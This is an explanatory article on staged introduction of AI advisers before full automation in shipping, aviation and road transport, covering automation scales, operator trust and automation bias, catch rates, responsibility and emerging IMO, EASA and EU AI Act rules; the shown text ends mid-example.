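# AI advice before full automation in ships, aircraft and road vehicles: the case for a staged introduction and the evidence on trust

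## What does it mean to introduce AI as an adviser before it acts alone?

An AI adviser in transport is a system that informs, warns or recommends while a human operator decides and acts. The operator is whoever is responsible at the time, whether a driver, a pilot, an air traffic controller, the officer of the watch on a ship's bridge, or a remote operator ashore. Developers and regulators in shipping, aviation and road transport often propose a staged introduction, in which the machine starts as an adviser and gets more authority only after each stage has met set conditions, until it performs the task alone. Much of the case for such plans depends on whether the people who work with the machine catch its errors, which depends on which tasks each stage leaves to them.

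### One turn, three arrangements

One example is a single function, avoiding a collision, on a cargo ship at night. Another ship is crossing from the right, six nautical miles away, and the two are closing at 24 knots, so they would meet in fifteen minutes. The international collision regulations require the cargo ship to keep clear, which it would usually do by turning right and passing behind the other ship.

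Suppose a ship's advisory system recommends a turn of 30 degrees to the right. The officer of the watch compares this with the radar and the lights outside, decides what to do, and gives the helm order. If the officer does nothing, the ship holds its course, so a wrong recommendation changes the course only if somebody acts on it. The system can also fail to recommend a turn when one is needed, for instance because its sensors have missed a small unlit fishing boat, and the officer's own lookout is then the only protection.

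In supervised automation, the same software controls the rudder by itself, while an officer must watch it and intervene when it errs. The officer's task changes from working out a turn to noticing that a turn already under way is wrong, finding a better one, taking over the helm and completing the manoeuvre before the ship runs out of room. If the officer does nothing, the machine's choice now stands. The officer also no longer receives recommendations that prompt a check, and if the system works well, may watch for weeks without having anything to correct.

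A fully automated system performs the task within its permitted conditions without relying on an operator to notice its errors, though someone may still be on board or in a control room ashore. The system itself must detect when conditions go beyond what it was designed for and then do something safe, such as slowing down or stopping.

In debate, people confuse advisory systems with supervised automation. "A human remains in control" is a strong claim about an advisory system, because the ship does not turn until a person turns it. Under supervised automation, it means only that a person could stop the turn if they noticed in time. An officer's good record at rejecting bad recommendations does not establish that the same officer would spot a bad turn after an hour of watching good ones. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts the general point, writing in a paper for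 a conference of civil aviation directors that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The difference between advising and acting alone can also shrink because of how the officer uses the advice. If an officer carries out every recommendation without examining it, the advisory system is in effect acting alone.

### Four functions that a machine can take over

A chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, FAA's *Automation* (2003), defines automation as a system's independent accomplishment of a function that a human formerly carried out. That leaves open how finely to cut the functions. "Avoiding a collision" is really several pieces of work, and a machine can do some of them and leave the rest. The division that researchers most often use comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.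 It has four stages, which on the cargo ship look like this:

1. Gathering information: radar, cameras and position reports pick up the crossing ship.
2. Analysing it: a computer works out how close the two ships will pass, and when.
3. Choosing: someone or something settles on a turn of 30 degrees rather than a smaller turn or a cut in speed.
4. Acting: the rudder moves.

Each stage can be automated to a different extent. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by the psychologists Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), adopts the term "degree of automation" from other researchers. The degree rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage. An alarm that identifies the specific danger has a higher degree than one that signals only that something is wrong, and a system that also recommends a response has a higher degree still.

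"Advisory" systems vary in how much of the decision they leave to the officer. A system that displays the predicted passing distance leaves the officer to work out a manoeuvre, while one that recommends a turn leaves the officer only to accept or refuse it. Parasuraman and his co-authors stressed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Here, the officer's task changes from finding a course to judging one, which is a different skill and may require different information.

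Two designs fall close to the border between advice and supervised automation. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people looked after a simulated life-support system, and the most automated aid carried out a whole repair by itself once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. An aid in an earlier study that they describe went ahead unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. On a ship's bridge, the equivalent messages would be "confirm turn" and "turning in 20 seconds unless cancelled". The machine moves the rudder in both designs, but if the officer is busy or asleep, the ship turns only under the second. The designs are therefore better classified by what happens when the operator does nothing than by who moves the rudder, which puts confirmation with advice and the veto with supervised automation.

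Ship regulation now uses the four functions too. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code, voluntary for now, for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), defines a "control action" as the acquisition of information, the analysis of information, decision-making or the implementation of actions. Equipment is "autonomous" if its makers have designed and verified it to determine such actions without human intervention under specified conditions. Read literally, that could include software that only analyses information. The preamble partly counters this reading by stating that enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS, but it also includes technology that augments the crew's functions as well as technology that replaces them. It is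 therefore not obvious from the wording whether the code covers a ship whose system only gives advice.

### The official scales for cars, ships and aircraft

Regulators and engineers in the three sectors have each built a scale of their own.

The common reference for road vehicles is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering standards body SAE International. Its levels run from 0, no driving automation, to 5, full driving automation, and it covers only systems that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. This excludes systems that inform, alert or warn the driver, as well as automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. In a chart for general readers, SAE International (2021) puts warnings and momentary assistance under Level 0. Either way, warning the driver about a collision does not raise a car's level.

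At Level 1 the car helps the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both. At both levels the driver must "constantly supervise". At Level 3 the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and the driver must take over when the system requests it. SAE calls this person the "fallback-ready user" in its table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. Level 4 is still restricted to limited conditions but never requires a takeover, and Level 5 has no such limits.

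SAE assigns levels by the role the design expects of each party, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops monitoring the road while a Level 1 cruise control holds the speed still has the role of driver. This matters for the argument about supervision because the label "Level 2" specifies the driver's duty without showing whether drivers fulfil it.

IMO used four degrees of ship autonomy in a review of existing treaties, which its safety committee finished in 2021 (IMO, *Autonomous shipping*). *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) describes the degrees. In Degree One, seafarers on board work with automated decision support. In Degree Two, people elsewhere operate the ship while seafarers remain on board, and in Degree Three they do so with no crew aboard. In Degree Four, the ship's own systems determine its actions. Degrees Two and Three therefore depend on where the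 people are, and a remote operator steering by hand without AI would fit either. No separate degree covers a ship that turns by itself while an officer on board watches. It would most naturally count as Degree One, along with ships whose systems only advise.

The new code's definitions use "modes of operation" (autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board), not the four degrees that Morgan writes it covers. For each mode, the shipowner or builder must describe which functions are autonomous, which people or software perform them, and who supervises. This description is more informative than a single number for the whole ship.

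The code also leaves the highest level of automation unclear. Crew and remote operators in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, and every ship needs a responsible human master. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of an advanced draft, Friedman (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the definition of "autonomous" and doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist under the code. The conflict is perhaps less sharp than she suggests. Full automation is compatible with requiring a human to take over after an alarm, because the system has already detected the problem, but not with requiring the human to discover the problem unaided. However, IMO also wants operators to be able to verify the system's decisions "as appropriate", which leaves each project to decide how closely they must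 watch the system.

EASA's scale describes the relation between an AI-based system and its human user, and it shows more clearly than the other two scales where advice ends. As EASA described it to the civil aviation directors, Level 0 systems collect and analyse information without direct contact with the user. Level 1 systems support the user's information gathering, analysis or decision-making. Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may run operations with limited or no real-time human intervention. EASA (2026) adds in its notice on the latest draft of its AI guidance that the user at Level 3 may be present remotely or not at all.

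The letters subdivide these levels. An essay by Mefby, a secondary source, describes 1A as improving what a person perceives and 1B as helping the person choose. An air traffic control tool that highlights two converging aircraft would be 1A, and one that proposes a new heading would be 1B. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a set of slides by Soudain, who manages the agency's AI programme, labels 2A cooperation, 2B collaboration, 3A human-AI supervision and 3B unsupervised automation.

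| What the operator does | SAE driving levels | IMO degrees of ship autonomy | EASA levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides and acts, with advice | No level of its own; a car with warnings only is Level 0 | Degree One | 1A and 1B |
| Border: advice ends, supervised automation begins | Between Level 0 and Level 1 | Inside Degree One | Between 1B and 2A |
| Watches and intervenes when the system errs | Level 1 (steering or speed), Level 2 (both) | No degree of its own | 2A and 2B |
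| Takes over on request, or supervises with limited real-time intervention | Level 3 (on request) | No degree of its own | 3A (supervision) |
| Has no part in catching errors | Levels 4 and 5 | Degree Four | 3B |
| Controls the vehicle from elsewhere | Not a level | Degrees Two and Three | Not a level |

The numbers are easy to misread. "Level 1" means advice in aviation, but on the road it means a machine that is already steering or controlling speed. "Degree Two" at sea need not involve AI. SAE's Level 3 and EASA's 3A share a row but match only roughly, because a Level 3 driver waits for a request to take over, whereas the 3A label implies someone who oversees the system. If that person has to find the system's errors, 3A is supervised automation at a distance. The scales also differ in what they classify. An SAE level describes whichever feature is engaged, so one car can change level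 several times on a journey, while an IMO degree describes a ship.

### Trust, reliance and the names of the errors

Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain. A ferry captain trusts a route adviser if she expects its course through a crowded strait to be safe. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system, accepting its output or not checking it. The captain relies on the adviser when she steers its course without plotting her own. Trust and reliance often go together, but an officer with three ships converging on him may rely on a system he barely trusts because he has no time to do otherwise.

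Reliance also matters to regulators. EASA proposes that an AI tool aviation organisations use in their own work may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If staff rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that fits the risk, so a tool described as advisory could still need qualification.

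Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself, as when a controller sees no conflict alert and clears an aircraft to climb without scanning the traffic. It can cause errors of omission and commission. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a driver changes lanes into a motorcycle because the blind-spot light stayed dark. A commission error is following wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down the engine that a diagnostic display names while the gauges point to the other one.

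Manzey and colleagues distinguish two routes to a commission error. The pilot may have read the gauges but followed the display anyway, which is a bias in deciding, or may never have looked at the gauges. The second closely resembles complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A driver who glances up from a phone once a minute while the car steers itself through roadworks is complacent. But someone who rarely checks a very reliable system when little is at stake may be allocating attention sensibly, so infrequent checking alone doesn't show complacency.

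The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the operator notices and corrects in time. If a system recommends 20 unsafe turns and officers replace 15 of them with safe ones, the catch rate is 75 per cent. By itself, the catch rate can overstate how well an officer judges the system's advice. An officer who distrusted the system enough to reject everything could have a very high catch rate but would also make many false overrides, which are rejections of correct advice.

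The share of unsafe outcomes from human and machine together is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)fh, where e is the share of the machine's choices that are wrong, c is the share of those wrong choices that the operator catches, f is the share of correct choices that the operator overrides, and h is the share of those overrides that lead to an unsafe action. With invented values of 1 per cent for e, 90 per cent for c, 1 per cent for f and 10 per cent for h, this is about 0.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the machine alone. About half of that 0.2 per cent comes from the operator overriding correct choices.

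The formula treats the catch rate, c, as constant for simplicity, but this may well be wrong. If operators check less as the machine improves, c falls along with the error rate, e. If the machine's error rate halves to 0.5 per cent but the catch rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent, as many errors get past the operator as before.

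## Why is an advisory stage proposed as the first step?

The usual case for starting with advice is that AI can already help on a bridge or in a control room, but nobody yet knows how to show that it can safely act alone there. *Autonomous ships are on the horizon*, an article by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, briefly makes this case for ships. Software is good at picking out ships, buoys and waves from sensor data. It is less dependable at choosing a manoeuvre, because when several ships meet at close quarters, the arrangement is probably new to it and its choice may be a guess. SINTEF's researchers also see no established method for measuring the uncertainty in a system's choice. They suggest that decision support, such as an electronic lookout, may be a natural first step, and that the industry should accept such systems gradually.

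That reasoning contains several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Set out separately, the argument has five premises:

1. Operators catch the machine's errors, so an imperfect system can enter service without adding much danger.
2. Operation yields the data that developers and regulators need to judge the next stage.
3. Users come to trust the system by working with it.
4. Regulators can approve an adviser sooner than a machine that acts.
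5. Responsibility stays clear, because a person still takes each decision.

### Who holds the premises, and what would refute them

SINTEF relies on operators to compensate for the machine's guesses. It argues that people must stay involved, and that operators in a remote centre could take control in complex navigation or when the system is very uncertain. But SINTEF considers the system's ability to assess its own uncertainty missing, so for now operators would have to notice the trouble unaided. Researchers could test whether operators can do this by mixing wrong recommendations with correct ones and measuring how many of the wrong ones they catch. A low catch rate would refute SINTEF's premise, as would a high rate that collapsed after months of good advice. SINTEF also expects an electronic lookout to allow safe operation with fewer crew, which works against the premise because fewer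 people would be left to notice what the lookout has missed.

The U.S. Coast Guard expects a voluntary period to produce data on how IMO's new code for autonomous ships works, and expects analysis of that data to show where the code needs changes before it becomes mandatory (*Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). Any ship at sea generates records, but the case for staged introduction requires that records made while an officer decides can predict how the system would perform without one. A system with a good advisory record could still perform badly alone. When an officer rejects a recommended turn, the records don't show what would have happened if the ship had taken it. When an officer improves a poor recommendation without recording the change, the voyage looks like a success for the system. Even accurate records may cover too few hours to show that accidents are rare.

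SINTEF expects gradual acceptance of decision support to build expertise and understanding, and expects people to trust a system more once they understand its choices. Seafarers also tend to ask for a gradual introduction. *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*, published by Airport Industry-News, quotes Soudain of EASA calling trust "critical", but the comment does not show whether an advisory stage produces trust. The premise that it does would be false if months of use left operators as wary as before. A more dangerous failure would be for their trust to grow just as fast with a poor system as with a good one, because the argument needs calibrated trust. Operators who trust a system more may check it less, which would conflict with the claim that they catch errors. Respondents to the survey also worried that human skills could decline as AI takes over tasks. A ship's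 officer who has not worked out a collision-avoidance turn for a year, for example, is probably worse at judging one that the machine proposes.

EASA's description of its rules is close to the claim that advisory systems can be approved faster than automatic ones. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency explains that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority and also considers safety impact when deciding how much assurance to demand, so low-risk applications can advance faster. Approval dates can test the claim, which would be false if an advisory system for pilots took as long to approve as an automatic system for the same task. That is quite possible for collision advice, because a wrong answer may kill people even though a pilot has to act on it.

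Responsibility differs from the other issues because a rule can settle part of it by naming who is responsible. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code gives the master overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore. Experiments and accident investigations can't refute that rule, but they can show whether the master had enough information, time and control to be fairly held responsible.

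The other premises all depend on the premise that people will catch the machine's errors. Officers' rejections help developers find those errors only if officers reject the recommendations that are wrong. Users who never notice an error cannot match their trust to the system's reliability. Regulators can set lower requirements for an advisory system largely because they count on a person to stop its mistakes. It is fair to hold that person responsible only if they had a reasonable chance of stopping them.

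### Aviation: an industry forecast that became a rulebook

European aviation has the most explicit sequence. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) puts assistance first, then teaming between humans and AI, then advanced automation. EASA took these levels from industry forecasts of the applications that companies would develop, so the order still needs a separate safety argument.

| Stage | Period given in the 2023 Roadmap | EASA's technical guidance |
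|---|---|---|
| Assistance (Level 1) | 2023 to 2025 and beyond | First version in 2021 |
| Human-AI teaming (Level 2) | 2025 to 2035 and beyond | Consultation draft in 2023, published in 2024 |
| Advanced automation (Level 3) | 2035 to 2050 and beyond | Consultation draft in June 2026 |

The Roadmap's examples of teaming are systems that help a pilot alone at the controls of an airliner, and "virtual co-controllers" that resolve conflicts between aircraft. EASA expected to approve the first Level 1 systems in 2025 and the first teaming systems around 2035. It stressed that the later date was a prediction, not a target. It also noticed that parts of the drone industry wanted to reach the last step sooner, but expected commercial air transport to advance in steps. In September 2026, EASA still described assistance to aircrew and controllers as an application the industry was exploring.

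The Roadmap's timeline sets the order in which EASA writes guidance and expects applications. It does not make a good record at Level 1 a condition for approval at Level 2, so a developer could in principle apply for approval of a teaming system without ever having sold an advisory one. The Roadmap is therefore not a staged introduction in the full sense.

In the Roadmap, EASA also considers software that keeps learning in service incompatible with current certification, because the assessed product would keep changing. To improve an adviser until it is fit to act, its developer therefore has to collect operating data, retrain the model and submit the new version for assessment. The version that eventually acts may then differ from the one with the good record, and somebody has to decide how much of that record still counts as evidence for the new version.

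EASA is turning this guidance into rules in two steps, first setting general requirements for trustworthy AI and then adapting them to each part of aviation. It published the first step, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The notice's detailed specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA intends them to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that industry had three months to comment. The proposal also allows what EASA calls "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to Bailey (2025) in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*.

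NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal, and it needs a second notice to connect its general specifications to the existing rules for particular aviation domains. EASA planned that notice for 2026, but its September 2026 account of its recent work mentions the first notice and not the second.

The third document is Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, a draft that extends the technical guidance to Level 3. EASA had planned it for 2025 but released it on 3 June 2026, and took comments until 12 August. Under the Roadmap, final Level 3 guidance is expected in 2028. If the Roadmap's forecasts are roughly right, EASA will finish that guidance about seven years before the first teaming systems enter service, so it will have no operating record from the stage before. This order makes sense because manufacturers need to know the requirements before they design an aircraft. But it means that experience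 at one stage can shape only later revisions of the rules for the next.

### Ships: the rules go through stages, and the machines need not

IMO plans to move from a voluntary code to a mandatory one, but its timetable includes no advisory period before remote or autonomous operation. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships, which the U.S. Coast Guard specifies as those of 500 gross tonnage or more. Morgan reports that IMO has postponed the question of passenger ships until it has experience from the voluntary phase. IMO plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

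An "experience-building phase" is planned between the voluntary and the mandatory code, in which governments and industry are to report how the code works in practice. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed in May 2026 to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. The voluntary code is therefore in effect without an agreed framework for the phase. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

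Much of what will determine whether the phase produces useful evidence is still undecided. The working group's draft instructions for December include a reporting template, a list of data fields and specifications for a data repository. The committee's report lists several proposals. Japan wants a standard feedback form with three categories. South Korea suggests three stages modelled on the experience-building phase for IMO's ballast water convention. One Sea, an association for autonomous shipping, asks for standardised data collection and strict deadlines. In discussion, some wanted reporting to be based on operational experience without becoming too burdensome, and there was concern about the limited capacity of developing maritime nations. If reporting is made light enough for everyone, it may leave out the information most needed to assess human oversight, such as how often crews rejected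 the system's choices and whether they were right to do so.

The committee also postponed work on human-automation interaction, the subject on which the argument for human oversight most depends. Saudi Arabia proposed including it in the code, but the committee decided that it fit better in the experience-building phase. Training for remote crews is being handled in a similar way, with high-level provisions in the voluntary code, guidance during the phase and mandatory standards at some later date. Owners can therefore already use the code to put autonomous functions into service, although IMO has yet to work out in detail how people should work with them.

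The timetable is tight. If members agree on a framework in December 2026, they will have roughly one to two years of reports by the time they develop the mandatory code in 2028. Several delegations called entry into force in 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, and accepted that it might have to revisit the 2030 target for adoption. Another view in the committee was that the target date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

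It is also unclear whether the code covers ships whose systems only advise. If it does not, their owners may have no reason to report under it, and the experience that IMO collects will come mostly from remote and autonomous functions. That experience would be valuable for writing rules about those functions, but it would do little to show whether an advisory stage prepares a ship for them.

### Does responsibility stay clear?

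A rule like the ship code's can name a person who had little power over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447. In her reading, public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes and gave too little weight to how the systems had shaped what the operators could see and do.

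This objection can also apply to an advisory system, because the officer who gives the helm order may lack the means to judge or refuse the advice. Suppose that an officer has 40 seconds to judge a recommended turn, cannot see the camera image behind it, and works for a company that demands a written explanation for every refusal. In practice he will accept the recommendation, and if the ships collide, the log will record a human order to turn. Under supervised automation, the log would at least record that the machine had turned the ship, so advice can make it easier to blame the operator for the machine's error.

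A master ashore can be worse off, because if the data link to the ship fails, they can no longer see the traffic or change the course but keep overall responsibility under the code. The IMO committee noted a view that connectivity and network governance need more attention, including an analysis of network capacity.

Ben Green extends the criticism from blame after accidents to the policies that put people in this position. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. As a result, the policies give a false sense of security and help to legitimise faulty algorithms, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to correct them. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all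 and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could review that case before the algorithm was adopted.

Green studies government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices, and the result may not fully apply to transport. A ship's officer has professional training, radar and a direct view of the sea, and often learns within minutes whether a decision was sound, while a judge who sees a risk score may never find out. Green's demand for evidence still fits staged introduction well, because anyone who uses human oversight to justify putting an imperfect system into service should be able to say how often that oversight works.

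Defenders of the present rules can reply that ships and aircraft need a named responsible person anyway. Somebody must have the authority to refuse advice, slow the ship or call for help before anything goes wrong. The SOLAS convention, the main treaty on ship safety, protects this authority by forbidding owners to stop a master from making decisions the master judges necessary for safety. After an accident, investigators and victims need someone who can account for what happened. If no one on the operating side had that duty, the software supplier, the sensor maker and the shipowner could each blame the others.

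This reply is sound, and Elish's argument does not require abolishing the role. Being answerable for a voyage is different from carrying all the blame for it. A master can answer for what a competent person could have noticed and done in the time available, while the owner answers for crewing and training, and the developer for the system's design and known weaknesses. The responsibility premise still holds in this form, but it no longer independently supports an advisory stage, because the master's share depends on whether the master could feasibly have caught the error. EASA similarly advises aviation authorities to ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible under advanced automation.

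### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 explicitly addresses over-reliance. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The article particularly mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. The legislators evidently thought this bias needs special attention when AI gives advice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an advisory stage is safe because a human decides.

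Article 14 requires fairly little on automation bias, and less than Green's proposal would. An operator can understand automation bias well and still miss a wrong recommendation. The article sets no minimum rate at which operators must catch such errors and does not expressly require anyone to measure that rate, so a provider could perhaps meet this requirement with good instructions and a sensible display.

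Article 14 does not apply directly to most vehicles, aircraft and ships' equipment, because these products already have their own approval systems and the legislators did not want to interfere with them. The Act instead amends the sector laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. Article 108 does this for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. Other articles make similar changes to the laws on motor vehicles and marine equipment. European protection against over-reliance by pilots and drivers will therefore depend on how each sector's regulators turn a general requirement into specific rules, and how soon they do it.

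This division puts similar advisory systems under different rules. The Act lists AI safety components in road traffic management as high-risk, so Article 14 will apply directly to, for example, a safety system that recommends lane closures to a motorway control room, while a collision warning in a car on the same road comes under vehicle law. At sea, the marine equipment directive covers equipment that needs a flag state's approval under international treaties. An optional program that suggests courses to the officer of the watch probably falls outside the directive and, if so, may face no duty under Article 14.

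The last stage of EASA's sequence fits Article 14 badly. In the Roadmap, a human can override a Level 3A system but not a Level 3B system. A Level 3B system could, for example, land a drone safely after the control link has failed, when no one can oversee it. EASA warned in 2023, when the Act was still a draft, that Article 14 might have to change before autonomous products could go into use. Under the final Act, the Commission must take the article into account in aviation rules but need not copy it word for word.

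## How does trust in a machine form, and when is it well placed?

The case for starting with advice assumes that operators learn during the advisory period how far they can rely on the machine. Psychologists first studied this kind of learning in simulated factories, where people could run a process by hand or leave it to automatic controllers.

### Experiments in a simulated dairy

In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. The plant developed faults, and the researchers tracked the participants' trust in the automatic controllers and their choices between automatic and manual control. They concluded that these choices depended on the participants' trust in the controller and their confidence that they could do the job by hand. Someone who trusted a controller only moderately might still leave it on if they trusted their own skill less.

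Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, reported two experiments with a similar task. Participants' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Participants used the controllers they trusted and did the work of the others by hand. The more they trusted a controller, the less they monitored it.

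That last result supports the worry that growing trust could lower the catch rate. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also found that participants checked controllers more often when they did not trust them. The direction of cause is less certain, because distrust may lead people to check a controller often, or frequent checks may reveal faults that make them distrust it.

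Lee also tested how well trust and self-confidence together predict what people do. In one experiment, a statistical model that combined the two with a fixed bias for each person accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in the use of three controllers. This is a close fit, but the personal biases contributed to it, so the figures do not measure the influence of trust alone.

People's confidence in themselves can also be misplaced. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did. In another study, errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. An experienced pilot on a home route might therefore reject correct advice because they overrate their own plan, even if they judge the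 adviser accurately.

The dairy experiments concerned automation that people could switch off, which the dissertation *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* distinguishes from automation that is always present. A small body of research suggests that trust and self-confidence determine whether people switch optional automation on, while its accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not. With automation that is always present, accuracy, difficulty and earlier experience also affect how much people depend on it. A collision warning that nobody can turn off belongs in the second group, so the dairy results may not fully apply to it.

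### What people base their trust on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Suppose a route adviser has an excellent performance record on ocean crossings and a captain consults it in a harbour. If its designers never meant it for harbours, that record is a poor reason to trust it there.

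Muir had expected trust in machines to grow in the same order as trust between people, from predictability through dependability to faith. In the experiments with Moray, the order was reversed. Participants had read a description of what the automation was for, and they had faith in it before they had seen much of its behaviour. Later replications instead found that dependability predicted trust best from the start. In Lee and See's view, trust follows no fixed order and develops from whatever information is available. On the first day of an advisory stage, that information comes mostly from the manual, the training course and colleagues.

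Trust can also come from a system's official status. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. A certificate of approval could create similar trust in an AI adviser, which would be reasonable if the approval tests covered the conditions on the route. But Lee and See warn that trust based on belonging to a category can collapse when conditions become abnormal.

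Hoff and Bashir, in a 2015 review of 127 experiments, arranged the influences on trust differently, by where they come from:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as workload and risk.
- Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of the system.

An advisory stage mainly affects learned trust, which each person develops through their own experience with the system. If half of a ferry's officers leave during a two-year trial, their replacements start with their own dispositions and the system's reputation on board, regardless of what the trial taught the officers who left.

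### When trust is well placed

Trust can be too high or too low. Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their possible benefits. They give undertrust as much weight as overtrust, and use three terms to describe how well trust matches a system's capability.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Resolution is how finely trust reflects differences in capability, and it is low when a person trusts a good system and a poor one almost equally. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function rather than to the whole system, and the degree to which it follows changes in capability from one moment to the next.

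In an invented example, a ship's adviser is right in 99 per cent of encounters in open water, 95 per cent near the coast and 70 per cent in dense traffic. If 80 per cent of its encounters are in open water, 15 per cent near the coast and 5 per cent in dense traffic, it is right about 97 per cent of the time overall. An officer who expects 97 per cent everywhere overestimates the adviser by 27 percentage points in dense traffic, where a wrong turn leaves the least room to recover. A staged introduction needs trust that is calibrated to each setting, so that it falls when the ship enters dense traffic.

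People can confine their distrust to part of a system, to some extent. In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to an independent component. On a ship's bridge, an officer who has seen the AI adviser miss a fishing boat might doubt its predicted passing distances, even if they are sound, but still trust the autopilot as before.

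### How trust falls and recovers

Faults do not affect trust all at once. Lee found that their effects spread over several trials, and Lee and See report that a simple equation, in which the largest effect comes immediately and the rest fades away, can describe the change. One way to write such a process is

new trust = old trust + k × (observed performance − old trust),

where k is the fraction of the gap that trust closes after each experience. Take a k of 0.2 and a captain whose trust in a route adviser is 90 out of 100. One bad voyage, which she would score at 40, lowers her trust to 80. If every later voyage scores 90, her trust goes to 82, then 83.6, and needs eleven good voyages to come within one point of where it was.

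Trust probably recovers more slowly than the equation predicts, because the equation weights good and bad experiences equally, while Lee and See report that trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour. Trust can also stay below its old level even after the system has improved. One reason may be that operators who have switched to manual control no longer see what the automation would do, so they get no evidence that it has improved.

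An advantage of advice is that an officer can regain trust in the machine without giving it control of the ship. An officer who has stopped following the recommendations can still read them and compare them with what the traffic does, whereas a machine that steers can be observed only while someone lets it steer. The comparison is imperfect because nobody learns how a rejected turn would have ended.

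Trust can depend more on whether a fault is predictable than on how large it is. Lee and See describe experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. People who know about a fault beforehand can work around it and will still rely on the automation. If a route adviser always underestimates the current by half a knot, a captain can add half a knot. So explaining a failure can help repair trust, but the repaired trust is well placed only if the operator allows for the fault or the developer has fixed it.

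An error can reduce trust even when it is corrected in time. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, but every participant ended up with a correct schedule. The error still reduced trust in the adviser, and when an AI assistant had visibly caught it, trust in the assistant did not rise. The experiment is only indirect evidence about operators, because the participants received advice instead of supervising a machine and the errors were a human's. If the result extends to operators, a system could prevent several mistakes by an officer without gaining much trust, and then lose trust over a single mistake of its own that the officer corrected.

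### What an uneventful trial does to trust

In the equation above, trust follows observed performance, which depends on the situations that arise and on whether the operator notices errors. Suppose two advisers are never wrong in ordinary encounters, but in hard ones, such as three ships converging in a narrow channel, adviser A is right 95 per cent of the time and adviser B only 50 per cent. Suppose also that one encounter in 500 is hard and that each officer has 300 encounters during the advisory stage.

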